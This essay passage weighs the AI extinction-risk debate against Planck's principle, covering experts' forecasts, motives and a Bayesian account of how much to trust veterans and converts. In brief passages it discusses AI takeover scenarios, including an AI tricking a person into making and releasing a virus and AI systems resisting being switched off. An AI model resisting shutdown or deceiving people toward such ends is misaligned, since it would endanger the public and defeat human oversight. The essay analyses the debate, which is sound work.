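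More often, people explain away their opponents' views without mentioning Planck. In *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticised the linguist Noam Chomsky's dismissal of language models. One reader asked whether Chomsky was just an old man telling people to get off his lawn, and the next told Aaronson to disclose that OpenAI was paying him.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses this kind of explanation at length against sceptics in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He compares AI researchers who play down the danger to tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe, and argues that people whose careers and share options depend on AI will find it hard to accept that it may be unsafe. Sceptics have been at least as personal, and he quotes them describing people who worry about AI risk in terms including "crazy", "paranoid" and "megalomaniacal".

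Yampolskiy also applies two standards to expert opinion. He accuses sceptics of dismissing a scientific consensus among safety researchers, but when sceptics reply that most AI researchers aren't worried, he answers that truth isn't decided by vote. He also disputes their claim about the majority, which is fair, but his objection to voting applies equally to the consensus he cites.

### A forecast has no winner yet

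The AI dispute is about a forecast, unlike the dispute over atoms. In September 2026 Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Soares called extinction the most likely outcome. In the same month Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* that "we are very far away" from such dangers. He said he would worry much more about an escaped virus.

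Extinction would settle the dispute over AI risk, but nobody would survive to record the result, and ten years without it would settle little. Someone who puts the chance of extinction in that decade at 10 per cent gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of surviving it, while someone who puts the chance at zero is certain of survival. If humanity is still here in 2036, the evidence will favour the second view by only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1 to 1.

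Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected to the extinction forecasts, arguing that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Her demand is reasonable, but it applies equally to "very far away", which gives no date. Both positions also rest on smaller claims that researchers can test, such as whether AI systems resist being switched off. At a United Nations event that month, Bengio made a similar distinction between what scientists know about AI risks and what they can only plausibly extrapolate (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, 2026).

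A sceptic of AI risk who is still unmoved in 2035 might turn out to be wrong, like Priestley defending phlogiston, or right, like the chemists who never believed in polywater. The AI dispute is also about what to do, whereas scientists could accept that atoms exist without deciding how much risk to tolerate. Two people could agree that the risk from AI is 2 per cent and still disagree about whether that justifies slowing down.

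### Each side has an old guard

Planck could name the authorities who resisted his ideas, but in AI, who counts as the old guard depends on the year and the question. In 2009 a panel convened by the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about large-scale loss of control. At that time, it was easy to see people worried about these risks as outsiders challenging an establishment.

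By 2023 the establishment had split. In the public debate that prompted *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*, Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Bengio now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Another member, the Google DeepMind executive Joelle Barral, said in September that "investing in fear is not that helpful".

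A scientist who is an outsider on one question may not be an outsider on another. Sutskever told Toronto Life that he and his colleagues had once been "clearly outside the establishment" and had since become the establishment. He was talking about neural networks, so his remark doesn't show which side of the risk dispute, if either, is the old guard.

People worried about AI risk have an old guard too. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a writer who shares their worry is "really, really skeptical" of the abstract research that Yudkowsky's institute is known for. Outside that group, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has a central figure, Yudkowsky, but no central argument. They are not neutral, since critics have told them that their work will destroy the world. Still, either Yudkowsky or LeCun could easily be cast as the authority whom younger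 researchers must outlive, so the label doesn't help decide which of them is right.

### Opinion can't wait for funerals

Hubinger's forecast covers ten years. If careers last 35 years, fewer than a third of a field's members retire or die in that time. The field's rapid growth may change its opinion sooner, without any opponents leaving. If opinion swings decisively within the forecast period, the deaths of opponents will have had little to do with it.

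AI is also changing much faster than heat or the continents did. A sceptic who said in 2015 that dangerous AI was a long way off was judging systems that labelled photographs, while someone who says it today is judging systems that write software and break into computers. Repeating the statement now therefore makes a new claim, which needs new support. The same goes for anyone who became alarmed in the 2000s about programs that would rewrite their own code. Someone whose conclusion hasn't changed may have looked again each year or may have stopped looking, and we have to ask for their current reasons to find out which.

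### Money and the freedom to speak

Planck's opponents had reputations to protect but no business interest in their theory of heat, whereas many participants in the AI dispute work for companies whose value depends on how people see the technology.

This financial interest can explain either opinion. Yampolskiy thinks it leads people in the industry to deny danger because they fear regulation. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, thinks it encourages alarm. He says in *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* that extinction stories are "sci-fi" and help the leading companies to recruit. A critic quoted by VentureBeat in 2023 said that talk of extinction lets those companies argue that they should write the rules. If a financial motive can account for whatever an employee says, we can learn little from it about whether the employee is right.

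People's sacrifices are better evidence of their sincerity. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the industry was gambling with people's lives, and he denied that such fears were marketing. His resignation makes that denial more credible, but he could be sincere and still be wrong about extinction.

Planck's story also depends on scientists losing influence when they leave. Hinton gained an audience after leaving Google to speak freely, though he also left partly because of his age, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. A research engineer who left Google DeepMind in July 2026 went further, saying it might already be too late to avoid extinction. Leaving may make people franker, or the most frightened people may be more likely to leave.

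Coxon believes that people who stay at the companies understate their alarm in public. In a post quoted in Origo's Hungarian article *Áram nélkül, éhezve, káoszban* (2026), he wrote that many senior researchers sound cautious in the press but admit to serious fears in private. But he is campaigning for one side, and outsiders can't check private conversations. People employed to reduce AI risk could have the opposite problem, since someone who had stopped believing in the risk might also hesitate to say so.

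### Does eminence keep people out?

Azoulay and colleagues found signs that outsiders avoid a subfield while its star scientist is alive. People on both sides of the AI dispute complain of something similar, but their evidence is anecdotal.

The critic quoted by VentureBeat said that the attention given to extinction puts social pressure on researchers who study AI's present harms. A forum post, *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, makes the opposite complaint, that prominent people in AI safety welcome concern but turn away from anyone who concludes that it is too late. LeCun seems to have thought that sceptics were keeping quiet too. While he was at Meta, he asked experts who didn't believe in extinction threats to speak up, and The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is* describes the argument with Bengio that followed. His request doesn't show that sceptics were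 afraid to speak, because campaigners ask for support either way.

The most suggestive fact is that hardly any scholarly publications develop the sceptical position rigorously, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes. The paper therefore takes its arguments from the popular media. Sceptics may not be publishing because they fear for their reputations or can't get funding, but they may also think the danger too remote to be worth a paper, just as few biologists publish refutations of the Loch Ness monster.

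Researchers could test for deterrence by comparing who publishes on a topic before and after a leading figure moves to other work, with similar topics as controls. Leading figures change topics much more often than they die, but they may leave a topic because it is already declining, which would bias the result. Grants might be the best place to start looking for deterrence. Bao and colleagues review research in which grant panels marked down novel proposals while journals often favoured novel manuscripts. A newcomer with an unpopular view of AI risk might therefore be able to publish it but not get funding to work on it.

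### What a veteran's word is worth

Most readers can't assess the technical arguments, so they have to decide how much weight to give the people making them. Probability theory offers a way to think about that decision.

Take the claim that advanced AI built with today's methods would escape human control, and suppose that a reader gives it a 10 per cent chance of being true. Someone then asserts it. Let p be the reader's initial estimate, a the chance that this person would assert the claim if it were true, and b the chance that they would assert it if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the reader's new estimate should be

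pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

A veteran who has made the claim for twenty years will almost certainly make it again. If the probability of that is 0.95 when the claim is true (a) and 0.90 when it is false (b), an initial estimate of 10 per cent that the claim is true rises only to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.81), or about 10.5 per cent. Someone who used to reject the claim would be unlikely to adopt it without good evidence, so suppose a is 0.30 and b is 0.05. If that person converts, the same initial estimate rises to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.045), or 40 per cent.

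The same discount has to apply to people who deny the claim. All the figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| Who speaks | Chance of saying this if the claim is true | Chance of saying this if it is false | Reader's estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran who asserts the claim | 0.95 | 0.90 | 10.5% |
| Convert who now asserts it | 0.30 | 0.05 | 40% |
| Veteran who denies the claim | 0.90 | 0.95 | 9.5% |
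| Convert who now denies it | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.8% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two chances, not on how likely the statement was to begin with. The veteran may know far more than the convert and may well be right, but the reader learns little from hearing them again because they would probably have said the same thing whether or not it was true. Their statement was more informative the first time, before anyone knew what they would say, and a reader who took it into account then shouldn't count it again each time they repeat it. With the same figures, a veteran who surprised us by giving up the claim would lower the reader's estimate from 10 to about 5 per cent.

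Nobody knows the real values of a and b. To estimate b for Hinton, we would need to know how often someone like him would become alarmed in a world where AI was easy to control, but we can observe only one world. Critics cited in Disconnect's *Geoffrey Hinton's misguided views on AI* think he has fallen for the ELIZA effect, the tendency to see understanding in a program that produces fluent text. If that made him four times as likely to become alarmed in the safe world, b would be 0.20 instead of 0.05, and the reader's estimate would be 14 per cent instead of 40. A reader who accepts the critics' diagnosis without evidence can lower the estimate to almost any figure by choosing a higher b.

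Scientists who change their minds may also be reacting to something the reader has already taken into account. If ChatGPT alarmed both Hinton and the reader, Hinton's change of mind is further evidence only to the extent that he could see something in ChatGPT that the reader couldn't. Hinton and Bengio have known each other for decades and were responding to the same systems, so their changes of mind are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be.

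A bigger problem is that conversions make news and unchanged minds usually don't. Suppose that ten experts start out unworried, and that each independently has a 30 per cent chance of converting if the claim is true and a 5 per cent chance if it is false. A reader who knows what all ten did should arrive at the following estimates:

| Converts among the ten | Reader's estimate, starting from 10% |
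|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 74% |

A single convert should make this reader less worried than before, because the other nine have seen the same evidence and not changed their minds. A reader who hears only about the convert would instead put the probability at 40 per cent. With a hundred such experts, we should expect about five to convert even if the claim is false, so hearing that somebody has converted would be almost no evidence. To use conversions as evidence, we need to know how many people could have converted and didn't, and nobody has compiled that list for either side.

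### Judging the arguments themselves

These calculations concern how much to trust a person's word and have no bearing on an argument that the reader can examine directly. Treating a sceptic's salary or a worried researcher's reading habits as a refutation is an example of the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* also advises readers to judge the argument and not its maker's pedigree. It suggests that experts may be no better than novices at forecasting more than a decade ahead when the forecast depends on several assumptions. That may be true of the forecast as a whole, but experts can still test some of the assumptions.

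In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, the philosopher Leonard Dung divides the case for concern into four premises. They include the claims that AI capable of disempowering humanity is practically possible by 2100, and that competition and poor coordination will lead somebody to build it. If a reader gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has a probability of about 41 per cent. At 40 per cent each, it is under 3 per cent. Two readers can compare their figures to see which premise they disagree on, without considering Dung's age or funding.

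Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, objects that every doomsday scenario depends on a long series of conditions, and that the disaster won't happen if any one of them fails. This is a good argument against any particular scenario, but Yampolskiy answers that there are countless ways for AI to become dangerous, so blocking one of them doesn't make us safe. Both points are sound, and how much each matters depends on whether the different routes to disaster share a condition that is likely to fail.

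One possible weakness in the case for AI risk is that a rogue AI would have to act in the physical world. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that it would run into many physical limits, and that researchers could reduce the danger at several natural checkpoints. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that making a virus requires the right ingredients in the right order and at the right temperature, and that getting any of these wrong makes the whole process fail. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, also quoted by Scripps News, finds it easy to imagine a cleverer system tricking a person into making and releasing a virus, since many people already ask AI which laboratory experiments to run.

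Yampolskiy says that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on its safety, just as an expert on cement may not know where to put the emergency exits. By the same reasoning, an expert on AI safety may know little about viruses. Virologists can judge better than veterans of either camp how far a deceived scientist could get before noticing something was wrong.
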